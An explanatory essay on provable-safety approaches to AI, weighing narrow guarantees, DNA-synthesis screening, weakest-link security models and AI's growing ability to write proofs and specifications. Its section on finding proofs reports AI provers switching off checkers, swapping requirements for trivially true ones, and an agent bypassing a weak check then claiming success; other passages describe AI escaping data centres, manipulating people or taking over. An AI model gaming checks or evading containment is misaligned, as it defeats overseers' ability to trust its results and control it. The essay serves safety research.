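Ammann's case for reducing catastrophic risk relies on defensive deployments. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists verified hardware, verified software, and secure power, water and transport systems. These would limit the damage a malicious person or rogue AI could do, and might give governments a more stable period in which to deal with more capable AI.

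Narrow guarantees could also help rivals to keep agreements. One of Ammann's examples is a proof that a data centre has not used more than an agreed amount of computation to train a model. A company could prove this without giving away its secrets by using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that a statement is true. Dickson objects that nobody can easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann would use cryptography to tie the proof to a particular machine, but acknowledges that people would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the hardware. Verifying limits on computation seems to be one of the few narrow uses that could directly affect how companies develop dangerous AI.

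### Screening DNA

The most direct defence against a catastrophe among Ammann's proposals concerns DNA synthesis, which anyone building a newly designed virus would need. The proposal starts from the test of whether a virus's proteins could help it to enter a human cell, and turns it into a wider system of defence:

1. Researchers calculate how strongly the protein from each DNA fragment would bind to proteins on the surface of human cells. They include fragments that someone could make by altering others with ordinary laboratory equipment.
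2. They flag every fragment that might help something to enter a cell, and look for an antibody that would neutralise it.
3. Synthesisers refuse to make a flagged fragment if no such antibody exists.
4. Hospitals and clinics get the means to produce the antibodies, while a monitoring system looks for the flagged sequences in samples from the environment.

Ammann offers this as an illustration and says it is too hard for current capabilities. Dickson doesn't expect provably safe DNA synthesisers at all. Ammann's test avoids the whole-body simulation that Dickson thinks would be necessary, but it has other difficulties.

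Suppose a virus has 30 proteins and human cells have 3,000 kinds of surface protein. Testing each viral protein against each human one takes 90,000 calculations, which is manageable if each calculation is reliable. But HIV normally uses two human proteins, one to attach to the cell and another to get inside. A test that only checks whether a single human protein is enough for entry could therefore wrongly classify HIV as safe. Testing each viral protein against every pair of human proteins would take about 135 million calculations.

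The full proposal avoids this problem by considering binding, since HIV does bind strongly to the first of its two human proteins. The drawback is that many useful drugs also bind to human cells, as Ammann acknowledges. The proposal includes the antibodies so that synthesisers can still make these drugs, so the system's safety depends partly on whether clinics could produce and distribute an antibody quickly enough in an emergency.

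Even a perfect test of entry into human cells would miss some biological threats. Some bacteria make people ill without entering their cells, and a virus that kills crops or livestock might also pass the test. Hatfield-Dodds has suggested that anyone who thinks such gaps are easy to close try writing a specification that would block unsafe outcomes in a biology laboratory without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt is a biologist known for work on spreading altered genes through wild populations, which could be very beneficial or very dangerous depending on the details.

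Dickson also argues that if proofs can't handle relatively straightforward threats like this one, they are even less likely to prevent humans from losing control of AI. This doesn't quite follow, because a proof that an AI can send only a few permitted messages out of a data centre involves no biology, and engineers already know how to write small verified guards of that kind. His argument is stronger against a gatekeeper that must judge what would happen if someone acted on a message. If the message contains the design of a new protein, the gatekeeper needs the same knowledge of biology as the synthesiser.

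### Whether narrow systems add up

Ammann accepts that each application is narrow, but argues that people could still achieve wide coverage by using the same workflow, tools and methods in one domain after another. A first deployment would then be valuable both for what it protects and for reducing the work needed for the next one.

Some evidence suggests that the modelling language is general. The ARIA SgAI Notebook uses the programme's Petri nets to describe an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. An earlier ARIA SgAI Notebook post by Vilkinsons cites a theoretical result that these nets can represent almost any system in which software controls physical processes. But describing a system doesn't mean that anyone can prove much about it, because a more expressive language generally also allows models that are harder to verify.

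Knowledge of a domain is also harder to reuse than software. If a new application needs a year to build the world model and another to produce the proofs, using AI to produce the proofs in a day still leaves a year of work. HASH's interviews were about one industry, and a team working on water supply would need different experts. In the June interview, Vilkinsons expected the lessons to transfer to many other domains, and HASH hoped to work next with companies in chemicals, defence and food production. Success in those industries would be much better evidence for Ammann's claim than more examples of models.

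A general workflow would also leave out the domains that don't suit it. For example, an AI would manipulate people through conversation, which Ammann considers too open to specify formally. Verifying thousands of grids and supply chains would not prevent this manipulation, but it could reduce the harm a manipulated person can do afterwards, such as by making a power station hard to sabotage.

One critic also argues that requiring a proof for every dangerous use would almost certainly make an AI uncompetitive, even with a massive effort to improve verification. If two companies had equally good models, but one could do only the fifth of its customers' work that it could verify, most customers would choose the other. The first company would then be under pressure to drop the requirement.

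The objection is weaker where nobody would use an unverified AI anyway. In a control room or a medicine supply chain, verified AI mostly competes with human planners and older software. Vilkinsons pointed out that 99% accuracy is fine for a sales tool but not for making sure a hospital doesn't run out of drugs. A company might be unable to sell its AI for such uses without a guarantee. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that developers can reuse a world model and specification with a new AI model, which spreads their cost over time.

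Neither reply works for general assistants that write, negotiate and do research. Customers already use them without guarantees, and many of their tasks have no adequate specification. Narrow deployments can therefore spread commercially in industries that already demand assurance, but extending the requirement to every dangerous use would probably take a law that also applied to competitors abroad.

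### A bet about a lock

One project advocates have proposed is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a great proposal and a compact test of the whole approach. He offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or because someone picked the lock. He would risk up to $10,000 at odds of up to ten to one. Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wanted to take the bet.

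A lock is a good test because it is small but physical, and because people will actively try to defeat it. The model has to cover how metal parts bend and how much they vary between copies, as well as what a person with tools might do. Hatfield-Dodds proposed these terms:

- He wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the proof doesn't show that nobody can pick it mechanically, or if there are fewer than three consistent physical copies.
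- If the lock exists, Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick it by the end of 2027 and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if someone succeeds.
- If it is unclear whether anyone made the lock, or nobody makes a credible attempt to pick it, each gives half his stake to a charity they both choose.

Hatfield-Dodds also wanted the design to allow at least a thousand different keys, and wanted lock-pickers to see it in advance. Goldhaber accepted most of the terms but questioned the need for three copies, because he thought even a single prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that people would need spares if someone damaged the lock while trying to pick it, and suggested calling the bet a draw if such damage cut the attempt short.

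Other readers asked what would count as picking the lock, since someone might build a device that opens it without damage but by a method no locksmith would recognise. One suggested agreeing on a definition before the bet began. Another replied that finding an adequate definition was a large part of the difficulty of proving anything about the lock, so the bettors should leave it to whoever attempted the proof and let an arbiter judge the result.

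Goldhaber later put his chance of winning below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical engineering to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work. By then the bet was close to fair for him even at the longest odds offered, ten to one, where a bettor breaks even with a chance of about 9%.

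The deadline for the design and the three copies is 31 December 2026. If it passes without a lock, Hatfield-Dodds wins on his proposed terms. But the result will be better evidence of how little physical work the field has started than of whether such a proof is possible, and it will be much less informative than a failed attempt would have been.

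## The argument that only a finished program protects

A lock that nobody can pick won't stop a burglar who finds an open window. A critic could say the same about any unfinished provable-safety program. The argument has three premises:

1. The decisive danger comes from an AI, or a person using one, that can search for any remaining weakness.
2. Against such an attacker, a system is only as safe as its least protected path.
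3. An unfinished program leaves some path open.

If all three are true, unfinished work adds almost nothing, and provable-safety research has an all-or-nothing payoff.

Tegmark and Omohundro come close to stating the first two premises. They think that if no proof of safety exists, it is "very likely that malicious AGIs will find the vulnerabilities and exploit them". (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can do most of what people can do.) In a talk, Tegmark said that against a superintelligent adversary, "trying is not enough. You need to succeed." But neither draws the conclusion, since they also expect early gains from unfinished work. Anyone who accepts both the premises and the early gains has to explain where the argument goes wrong.

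Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI rests partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every case the axioms allow. It follows that if a safety property has no proof, some case must violate it. Since computers have only finitely many states, they conclude that there must be a way to cause the violation, and that a powerful enough AI may find it.

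The theorem is about whether a proof exists, though, not whether anyone has found it. The laser cutter was safe before its engineer wrote anything down. A large program that is safe also has a proof, if only a list of every state it can reach, but the list may be too long for any computer to check. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe without explicit proofs, but they worry that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate.

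In a later comment, Omohundro made the more modest claim that a complex system with no proof of its safety properties is very likely to be unsafe. The record of ordinary software supports him. But his claim is only about systems without proofs, so it leaves open how much protection people get from proving half of what they need.

The second premise has a long history in economics. Economists used to assume that a community's supply of a shared good was the sum of what its members contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied two other rules: the weakest-link rule, under which the community gets only the smallest contribution, and the best-shot rule, under which it gets only the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer security and illustrated them with city walls. Suppose three builders raise their sections of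 a wall to 3, 3 and 1 metres. If the wall is only as good as its lowest point, the city effectively has a one-metre wall, and adding a fourth metre to either of the higher sections would not improve it.

### Ten ways in

Suppose a system has ten independent attack paths, a proof can close any of them completely, and a single breach is enough to cause disaster. The attacker tries every open path once and succeeds on each with probability p. With n paths open, the system survives with probability (1 − p)^n. The figures below are hypothetical.

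| Chance of success on each open path | Safety with none closed | Five closed | Nine closed | Ten closed | Share of the benefit from the first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 77% | 95% | 100% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 33% | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 3% | 50% | 100% | 3% |
| 0.99 | near 0% | near 0% | 1% | 100% | near 0% |

Against the weakest attacker, the payoff is almost proportional to the work done. Against an attacker at 0.2, half the work brings a quarter of the benefit, as on the earlier x² curve. Against one at 0.99, nearly all the benefit comes from closing the last path. The stronger the attacker, the closer the payoff is to all-or-nothing, even though the proofs are the same.

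The value of unfinished work therefore depends on how quickly attackers improve. Suppose defenders have closed five paths, have five left, and close one each year. If attackers take 15 years to go from 0.05 to 0.99, the defenders finish with ten years to spare, and their early proofs will probably have prevented some breaches. If a fast takeoff shortens the 15 years to nine months, five paths are still open at the end and the finished proofs have lost almost all their value.

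Attackers can also raise their chance of success by making more attempts. If each attempt on a path succeeds with probability 0.2, and attempts are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 21 attempts succeeds. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, but an AI running as thousands of copies can try many different tricks.

The paths may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the attacker knows a technique that opens every unproved path, and an 80% chance that he can open none. The system then has an 80% chance of being safe whether none or nine of the paths are closed, and a 100% chance when all ten are. A flaw that many paths share, such as a bug in a common software library, can make the payoff all-or-nothing even against a fairly weak attacker.

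### Weaker attackers

Defenders will face weaker attackers before they face one that succeeds 99% of the time. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the AI that gatekeepers are meant to contain might manipulate people, copy itself out of a data centre or do AI research unaided. Such an AI would be very dangerous, but some of its attacks would fail.

Goldhaber and Omohundro argued in 2024 that expanding the "formally safe zone" would make it harder for AI to take over. Gekker and colleagues similarly expect that securing only what people can define formally would substantially reduce the ways AI agents could exploit a system. That is probably true, but how much it helps depends on the attacker. Going from ten open paths to five roughly triples the chance of survival when p, the attacker's chance of getting through each path, is 0.2, but leaves it near zero when p is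 0.99.

Attackers who want money will also leave some open paths alone. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender who faces 25 possible attacks. The cheapest costs the attacker $15,000, each of the others costs $1,000 more than the one before, and a successful attack takes $25,000 from the defender. A defender who knows these costs does best to block the 11 cheapest attacks and leave the other 14 paths open. Nobody attacks, because none of the remaining attacks would make a profit.

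AI could undo this result by making attacks cheaper. If it halved every cost in the model, the most expensive attack would cost $19,500 and all 25 would be profitable. An attacker who wanted a catastrophe might not care about profit.

But AI also makes defence easier. In Varian's model of a contest between one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if his ratio of cost to potential gain is higher than the defender's. The defender then needs to do only enough to keep him out. A takeoff that reduced the effort needed for proofs faster than the effort needed for attacks would favour the defender, at least on the attack paths that proofs can close.

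Someone who accepts the first premise can grant all this and reply that weaker attackers don't cause the harm that matters most. People can recover from theft and blackouts, but perhaps not from losing control to a far-superhuman AI. Ammann hopes that secure infrastructure would make the transition to such AI more stable, and preventing some kinds of harm plausibly would. If a criminal group stole a leading AI model, or an attack brought down a country's power grid, governments and companies might handle the rest of the transition differently. Most bank fraud probably wouldn't have that effect, although preventing it is worthwhile for other reasons.

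### Alarms and second chances

Hoepman, in *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, rejects the second premise. He argues that well-designed secure systems are not chains. A house can have a burglar alarm as well as locks, and a company with a firewall will also monitor its network for intruders who get through.

One of his examples is a payment card that stores money on a chip. The operator records every transaction, so it can detect a copied card when the same number appears in two distant places at about the same time. It then blacklists the number, and card readers download the list. The copy soon stops working, so the thief can't steal much despite having broken the card's security.

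Suppose the attacker who succeeds 20% of the time tries the ten paths one by one, and half of his failed attempts set off an alarm that ends the attack. With no paths closed, the alarm raises the system's chance of survival from 11% to 67%. Closing five paths then adds less than one percentage point, because the attack is usually over before the attacker has tried more than a few. The alarm would be almost useless against an attacker who succeeds 99% of the time, since he would hardly ever fail.

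Layered defences are therefore a good reply to the claim that one open path means disaster, but they don't by themselves justify partial proofs. The defences and the proofs work best together when the proof protects the alarm, as it did with the geofence on the HACMS helicopter. Tegmark and Omohundro would like proofs that a device can detect every physically possible form of tampering. A device that detected tampering would erase its cryptographic keys, and a laboratory might destroy its dangerous materials. Tegmark and Omohundro also note that an attacker could trigger these defences deliberately to disable the equipment.

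Defenders may also be able to fix a weakness after someone exploits it. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops declined, but it rose sharply at foreign cash machines and in purchases where the buyer doesn't present the card. The attackers had looked for another weakness, as the second premise predicts. Many banks then began issuing devices that check PINs for online payments.

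Böhme and Moore's model shows how much these second chances matter. If defenders can invest only once and are very unsure which attacks are cheap, the best plan is to protect nothing, and attacks happen in every round. If they can add defences later, the best plan at the same level of uncertainty is to block seven threats at the start and wait to see where attacks come, which reduces attacks to 16% of rounds. Partial protection is worthwhile here because the defender survives each attack and learns from it.

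A bank can afford to lose some money while it learns, but there may be no second chance after an engineered pandemic or an AI's escape from human control. The second premise is strongest for such disasters, which are also the ones that provable-safety researchers most want to prevent.

### Choosing which paths to close

An unfinished program almost by definition leaves some path open, but defenders can choose which one. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of success on each of two easy paths and a 2% chance on each of the other eight. The system's chance of survival is 21% if defenders close none of the ten paths, 85% if they close the two easy ones, and 22% if they close two of the hard ones. A fifth of the work can therefore provide about four fifths of the benefit, if defenders know which paths are easy. The choice makes no difference against an attacker who finds every path easy.

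If different paths also lead to different disasters, the benefits of closing them add up. A proof that kept intruders out of nuclear launch systems would prevent one kind of catastrophe even if hackers could still empty bank accounts. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's decision to put nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first. They mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros, so closing some dangerous paths has required much less than a mathematical proof.

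Defenders have another advantage when an attack requires several steps, because they need to block only one. In Tegmark and Omohundro's example, terrorists have to design a virus, make its DNA and spread it with drones. If AI gives them a 99% chance of success at each step, the whole attack succeeds 97% of the time. Making any one step impossible reduces this to zero. This is Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, under which only the strongest barrier counts.

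But the barrier has to cover every way of taking that step. If 49 of the world's 50 makers of DNA synthesisers adopted a verified design, the terrorists would buy from the fiftieth or find an old machine. Securing DNA synthesis would still be an all-or-nothing project, though a much smaller one than securing everything. A comment under Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* mentions other goals of about the same size, including AI chips that provably work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

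The third premise also creates a problem for the finished program, because its trusted base may contain another way in. Omohundro himself has pointed to Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain parts of a memory chip so often that it changes data stored next to them. Tegmark and Omohundro describe another attack, in which someone hides a tiny capacitor in a chip. Each use of a rare instruction charges the capacitor a little, until it opens a back door. Either attack could succeed against software with a perfect proof if the model of the chip left that attack out.

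Suppose defenders close all ten known paths but miss an eleventh. Against an attacker with a 99% chance of success, the system's chance of survival is 1%, the same as if they had left one of the ten open. Someone who accepts the argument against unfinished work should therefore doubt the finished program too, unless they are confident that its list of paths is complete. But if the finished program could withstand an oversight or two, a nearly finished one should also provide some benefit.

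### One developer without guarantees

The argument can also be about how many developers use the guarantees. Even if researchers build a perfect gatekeeper, one developer who runs a dangerous AI without it may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of five developers independently has a 95% chance of using the gatekeeper, the chance that all five do is 77%. With twenty developers, it is 36%.

Tegmark and Omohundro recognized this problem in 2023. They noted that someone leaked a Meta language model within a week of researchers getting access to it, and that an anonymous hacker altered another open model to give it the goal of destroying humanity. That model was too weak to do so, but the hacker would not have installed a gatekeeper.

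In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds raises a related problem for proposals to build only "tool AI", which answers questions but doesn't act. Anyone can turn such a tool into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly ask it what a robot should do next and send the answer to the robot. Omohundro replied that governments could control AI more easily if it needed trillion-dollar data centres. But he feared that even models small enough for a phone might become able to cause harm, so he wanted infrastructure that could withstand them.

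The severity of the adoption problem depends on what the proofs protect. A gatekeeper protects the public only from the AI behind it, whereas a verified water plant is protected from everyone's AI, including that of a developer who ignores all the rules. The plant's owner benefits even if no other plant is verified, so verified infrastructure can spread one owner at a time. DNA synthesis falls in between, because protecting it requires the cooperation of every manufacturer but not of the terrorists who want to misuse the machines.

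The economic models are slightly more encouraging for gatekeepers than one might expect. Hirshleifer found that people contribute too little to most shared goods, but the shortfall tends to be much smaller under the weakest-link rule, since nobody can rely on others to make up for their neglect. He suggested that this explains why people behave unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

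In Varian's version, each participant is willing to match the others' effort up to a limit. That allows many stable outcomes, including one in which nobody does anything because nobody else does. A legal standard of care can help by giving everyone the same level to aim for. Tegmark has proposed a strict standard that would make it illegal to build AGI without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without knowing how often it harms people.

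However, the participant with the least to gain relative to what it gives up sets the limit on everyone's effort. A company that expects to win a race by skipping the gatekeeper has little to gain from using one, and a terrorist group has nothing to gain. Governments would have to enforce the standard across borders, and Ammann wrote in May 2026 that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

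Adoption could be slow even among people who want the guarantees. One commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's proposals thought most of them would need at least five to ten years of effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI to help. He worried mainly about changing how people work and replacing physical infrastructure, rather than about the proofs. Omohundro replied that programmers would only have to ask AI for verified software, not learn to verify it themselves. But he suspected the big changes wouldn't happen until AI had caused disasters. He and Goldhaber therefore suggested preparing plans and small working networks in advance, so that governments would have something to adopt after a first serious attack.

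This gives unfinished work another possible use, but only if the first disaster is small enough to recover from and leaves time to act. Both conditions might fail in a fast takeoff.

### Low ambition as a first stage

The same discussion also covered whether early results are too modest to matter. Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed formalising social institutions such as money, contracts and voting, as well as hardware and software. Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, doubted that anyone understood human values well enough to do this. He gave the example of someone who builds an impregnable fortress, then gives up his goals because an AI persuades him with a convincing but wrong argument. Dai asked whether that person's property had really been secure, and how anyone could define "secure" without referring to the owner's goals.

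Omohundro answered that the immediate danger was to voting, banking and communications, which AI-powered attacks could soon overwhelm. He suggested starting with precise versions of mechanisms such as prediction markets, so that people could be sure software implemented them correctly. Dai thought this was more feasible but much less ambitious. It would not deal with AI-made bioweapons or AI that manipulates people, so he didn't see how it could be an alternative to pausing AI development.

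Omohundro replied that the low ambition was only for the initial stage. He argued that without unbreakable hardware running correct software, nobody could build social contracts everyone could trust. He said he would welcome a pause if one were possible, and had signed an open letter calling for one. But he expected any pause to be short, and thought people should use the extra time to work out the parts of a provably safe infrastructure.

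Dai seems right that the first stage can't replace a pause. Omohundro defended it mainly as an input to later stages, which may come too late. The first stage can still provide some protection in the meantime. Omohundro mentioned that hackers had just found flaws in American voting machines, with too little time to fix them before an election. Dai himself suggested that focusing on such near-term problems might be more productive. But he also pointed out that cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler kinds of security, and asked whether any experts in formal methods thought AI-driven attacks could be defined soon.

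### Whole systems and false confidence

Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, objects that safety is a property of whole systems, including the people and institutions around the technology. On this view, a verified component isn't safe or unsafe by itself.

Omohundro largely agrees about whole systems. He lists ten ways criminals or AI could profit from taking control of self-driving cars, such as delivering explosives, blocking roads and causing crashes for money. A proof that a car stays in its lane and never hits anyone would rule out some of these, but not delivering explosives. He concludes that manufacturers will need proofs that cover software, hardware, road rules and laws together. Hatfield-Dodds concludes that developers should combine some formal verification with testing and whatever else works.

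Hatfield-Dodds's conclusion is more favorable to partial guarantees, because under it a proof can be useful without covering everything. The HACMS aircraft are a good example, although the same kernel would have protected very little in a system that gave every program access to the controls.

A partial guarantee might even do harm, if people trust it too much. Dai worried that researchers would prove an AI design safe and then discover a mistake in the proof or in their definition of safety. He said both kinds of mistake were still common in cryptography after decades of work. Some advocates' language could encourage too much trust. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that passing safety tests doesn't show that a system is free of risk, but then say that a mathematical proof does. A proof rules out only the risks covered by its specification, and only if its assumptions are true.

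Even supporters disagree about what to call the approach. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one researcher who works on it compared its methods to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but can cover one another's holes. He added that if others agreed, "guaranteed safe" was a misnomer. Another commenter thought the comparison fitted AI safety work as a whole better than this one approach.

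In the ten-path example, overconfidence can make a partial guarantee worse than none. Suppose each path has a 40% chance of letting an attacker in, and human monitoring reduces this to 20%. With monitoring and no proofs, the system has an 11% chance of keeping attackers out. Proving five paths secure raises this to 33%. If the operator then assumes the whole system is guaranteed and stops monitoring, the risk on each of the five unproven paths returns to 40%, and the system's chance of keeping attackers out falls to 8%.

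The operator can avoid this by continuing to monitor every path the proofs don't cover. But that would reduce the savings, so a company that adopted guarantees mainly to spend less on human checking might be reluctant to do it.

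## Whether AI will do the remaining work in time

The worked example with windows of 2, 5 and 12 years assumed that researchers would get through their ten-year program at a constant pace. Advocates expect AI to do most of the work, and to do it much faster. If they are right, researchers might finish even an all-or-nothing program within a fairly short window.

Suppose AI triples the pace of work after the second year. A five-year window then holds eleven years' worth of work at the old pace, two from the first two years and nine from the last three, so the program is complete with four months to spare. Only the two-year window still yields nothing, and the program's expected payoff rises from 30 to 70 on the first odds and from 10 to 40 on the odds that favour shorter windows.

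The speed-up has to come within the first two and a half years for the program to meet its five-year deadline. If it comes later, the expected payoffs fall back to 30 and 10, as if AI had not helped.

AI also has to speed up the work other than proofs. Suppose the eight years of work left after year two consist of five years of proofs and three years of other work. If AI makes the proofs ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest, the remaining work takes three and a half years, and the program misses the deadline by six months.

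### Finding proofs

In vericoding, a person supplies a formal specification, and an AI writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested nine models on thousands of such tasks in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). The tasks were in Dafny and Verus, which leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, and in Lean, where the AI has to construct more of it. For most tasks, each model got five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

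| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Tegmark quoted the last column in his November 2025 talk, but no single model achieved those rates. The tasks were also small, and solutions typically took fewer than 100 lines.

The Lean figure was out of date within months. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the Lean tasks for a thesis that Tegmark supervised. Under roughly the original procedure, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them, barely more than GPT-5's 22.5%. Yao then let the model reason before answering, build on its earlier attempts and search Lean's library of mathematics. With ten calls to the model per task, it solved 60.3%, at about 15 US cents a task. With fifty, it solved 95.0%, and Yao considers the benchmark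 effectively saturated.

AI agents have also proved properties of much larger programs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security software that agents wrote and verified, and estimates that the cost of this kind of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40. The same reduction would shrink the eleven person-years spent proving seL4 correct to between three and seven person-months.

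In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026), a specialist in formal methods, describes five weeks of work using ordinary AI subscriptions. He directed five long-running agents, which produced a compiler, a small program for running several tasks at once, and the design of a processor. He read none of the proofs. The result was only partly verified. Of the 902 one-bit memory cells in the first design he submitted for manufacture, 288 came from designs checked in Lean. Hickey also measured how much verification had added to the cost, but withdrew the figure the same day because a second run changed it by a factor of 52. Estimates like the 20-to-40-fold saving may be similarly unstable.

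Progress is even clearer in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. According to an announcement that Hickey cites, Anthropic's Claude raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2% in August 2026. Claude found the proof on its own in about a day and a half, two outside mathematicians reviewed it, and Lean checked a formal version.

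Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, as long as it can't get around the checker. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen out answers that switched off the checker or replaced a requirement with one that is always true. *The Prover Is the Judge* also reports an agent that got around a weak check and then claimed success. Engineers can prevent these tricks by locking the specification in advance and running the checker themselves. With those precautions, AI can already do a large part of the proving that provable-safety research needs, at least for software.

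### Writing specifications

Most safety requirements have no exact, agreed statement, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which has had one since 1859. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with proofs, but objects that "many of the greatest challenges arise earlier in the process, around modelling and specification".

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, explains why specifications are harder to check than proofs. Suppose someone asks an AI to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. They might want to keep one of the 2s or to delete both. An AI can write a precise specification for either meaning, with a matching program and proof, but only the user can say which meaning they intended.

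Some specification errors are easier to catch because people can test a specification with examples before anyone writes the program. They can check that it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required everything in the answer to appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty answer always satisfied it. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification strong, but an automated test found the problem by checking whether it would reject altered answers.

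Several measurements from 2026 suggest that AI writes fairly good specifications for small programs:

- *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) judged 169 of 188 AI-written specifications, or 90%, to be correct or defensible. Testing on random inputs caught errors in two specifications that an AI judge had approved.
- *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found 80 flawed specifications among the reference answers in existing Lean benchmarks. Claude's own specifications mostly failed by leaving out constraints, and better guidance cut its errors from ten per run to two.
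- *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a human review of 300 problems that, together with attempts to prove them, turned up 14 faulty specifications. For nine of the 14, a proof about the wrong statement had already gone through before the review.

A common mistake in the Lean benchmarks was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For the laser cutter, this would turn "if the door is open, the beam is off" into "the door is open and the beam is off". No working cutter could meet that requirement, so trying to prove it would expose the mistake. A missing constraint is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a real case in which a program mixed up the order of values when deriving a cryptographic key and still passed every proof, because nobody had specified the order.

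More capable models alone may not solve this problem. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested AI-written specifications on faulty programs, where a faithful specification should make the proof fail. Stronger models wrote more specifications that the checking tool accepted and more that made proofs fail, but many of those proofs failed for reasons unrelated to the program's fault, such as a mistake in the specification.

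Even a small error rate is serious in a large system. If a guarantee depends on 100 specifications, and each independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is only about 5%. With five specifications, it is about 86%.

People don't have to check every specification in a large proof. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project in which many AI agents work in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel. The agents write specifications for the kernel's individual functions, and if two of these conflict, the checker rejects the theorem about the whole kernel. People can therefore leave most of the internal specifications to the agents, but they still have to examine that theorem and its assumptions closely.

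AI can also make the important statements easier to read. Hickey had his agents restate each result in simpler terms and prove that the original implied the simpler version. A reader who relied on the restatement might underestimate what the agents had proved, but could not overestimate it. He left it to people to say what they want and to read what the AI has proved.

For the first job, Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder, which looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The method needs only a few questions, but it depends on the user recognising the right answer. Someone deciding how much risk a city should accept from an AI-run water supply can't settle it by looking at a few outputs.

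### Describing the surroundings

A guarantee about an AI's actions also needs a world model, and there is much less evidence that AI can supply one. Even for software, someone must describe the surroundings. *Pre-QED* (2026) considers programs that other programs call, such as a library for reading files. A proof has to cover every legal way of calling the library, but it will fail needlessly if it also covers illegal ways. *Pre-QED* proposes small test programs that can make any sequence of legal calls, and offers them as open challenges for AI provers.

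This is manageable for one library, but not for the whole internet. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagined a program whose ordinary requests happen to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Proving that program harmless would require a model of every system it might contact, including flaws nobody has found. The commenter thought AI might well prove that a program behaves as its author intended, but saw no way to prove that it harms nothing else.

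Omohundro would avoid much of this by instead verifying that the database server can withstand any request. That works for systems people can rebuild, but not for the human body.

Omohundro is also more optimistic about physical models than Dickson. He argues that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has models grounded in them. Another commenter replied that engineers rarely derive their models from those laws. Instead, they use measurements and approximations that suit a particular job, and build in large margins for effects they can't model. He argued that someone who knew only the fundamental theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure. If he is right, faster reasoning will not remove the need for experiments, which take time in a laboratory or a power station.

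*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts a more modest role for AI. It would suggest parts of a model, look for contradictions, and show experts surprising consequences of what they had written. It could also collect candidate models from scientific papers. People would still write and audit the final version, because a model written entirely by AI could contain mistakes or deliberate sabotage.

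This seems plausible for power grids and supply chains, where experts could recognise a bad model. However, the measurements above don't test it, because they cover only short programs with clear purposes, and no comparable score exists for models of physical systems. HASH had difficulties with medicine suppliers, such as missing data and unwritten procedures, which suggests that an assistant would save less time on such models than it does in Lean.

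### Help that comes too late

Dickson also objects that if verification needs help from an artificial superintelligence, the help will come "too late", because the superintelligence will already be dangerous. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the necessary abilities resemble those AI already has, such as writing code and solving mathematical problems, and that AI could gain them without a sudden takeoff.

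Events have supported this reply for proofs, since AI became very good at finding them while people could still direct it and check the results. AI also already helps with specifications. Dickson's objection is strongest for world models, because an AI that could reliably model a dangerous process might also be able to carry it out. For example, if an AI can predict which proteins would help a virus enter human cells, someone could use it to design such a virus. The knowledge needed for defence and attack would then become available at about the same time, so defenders would gain time only if they got access to the AI first.

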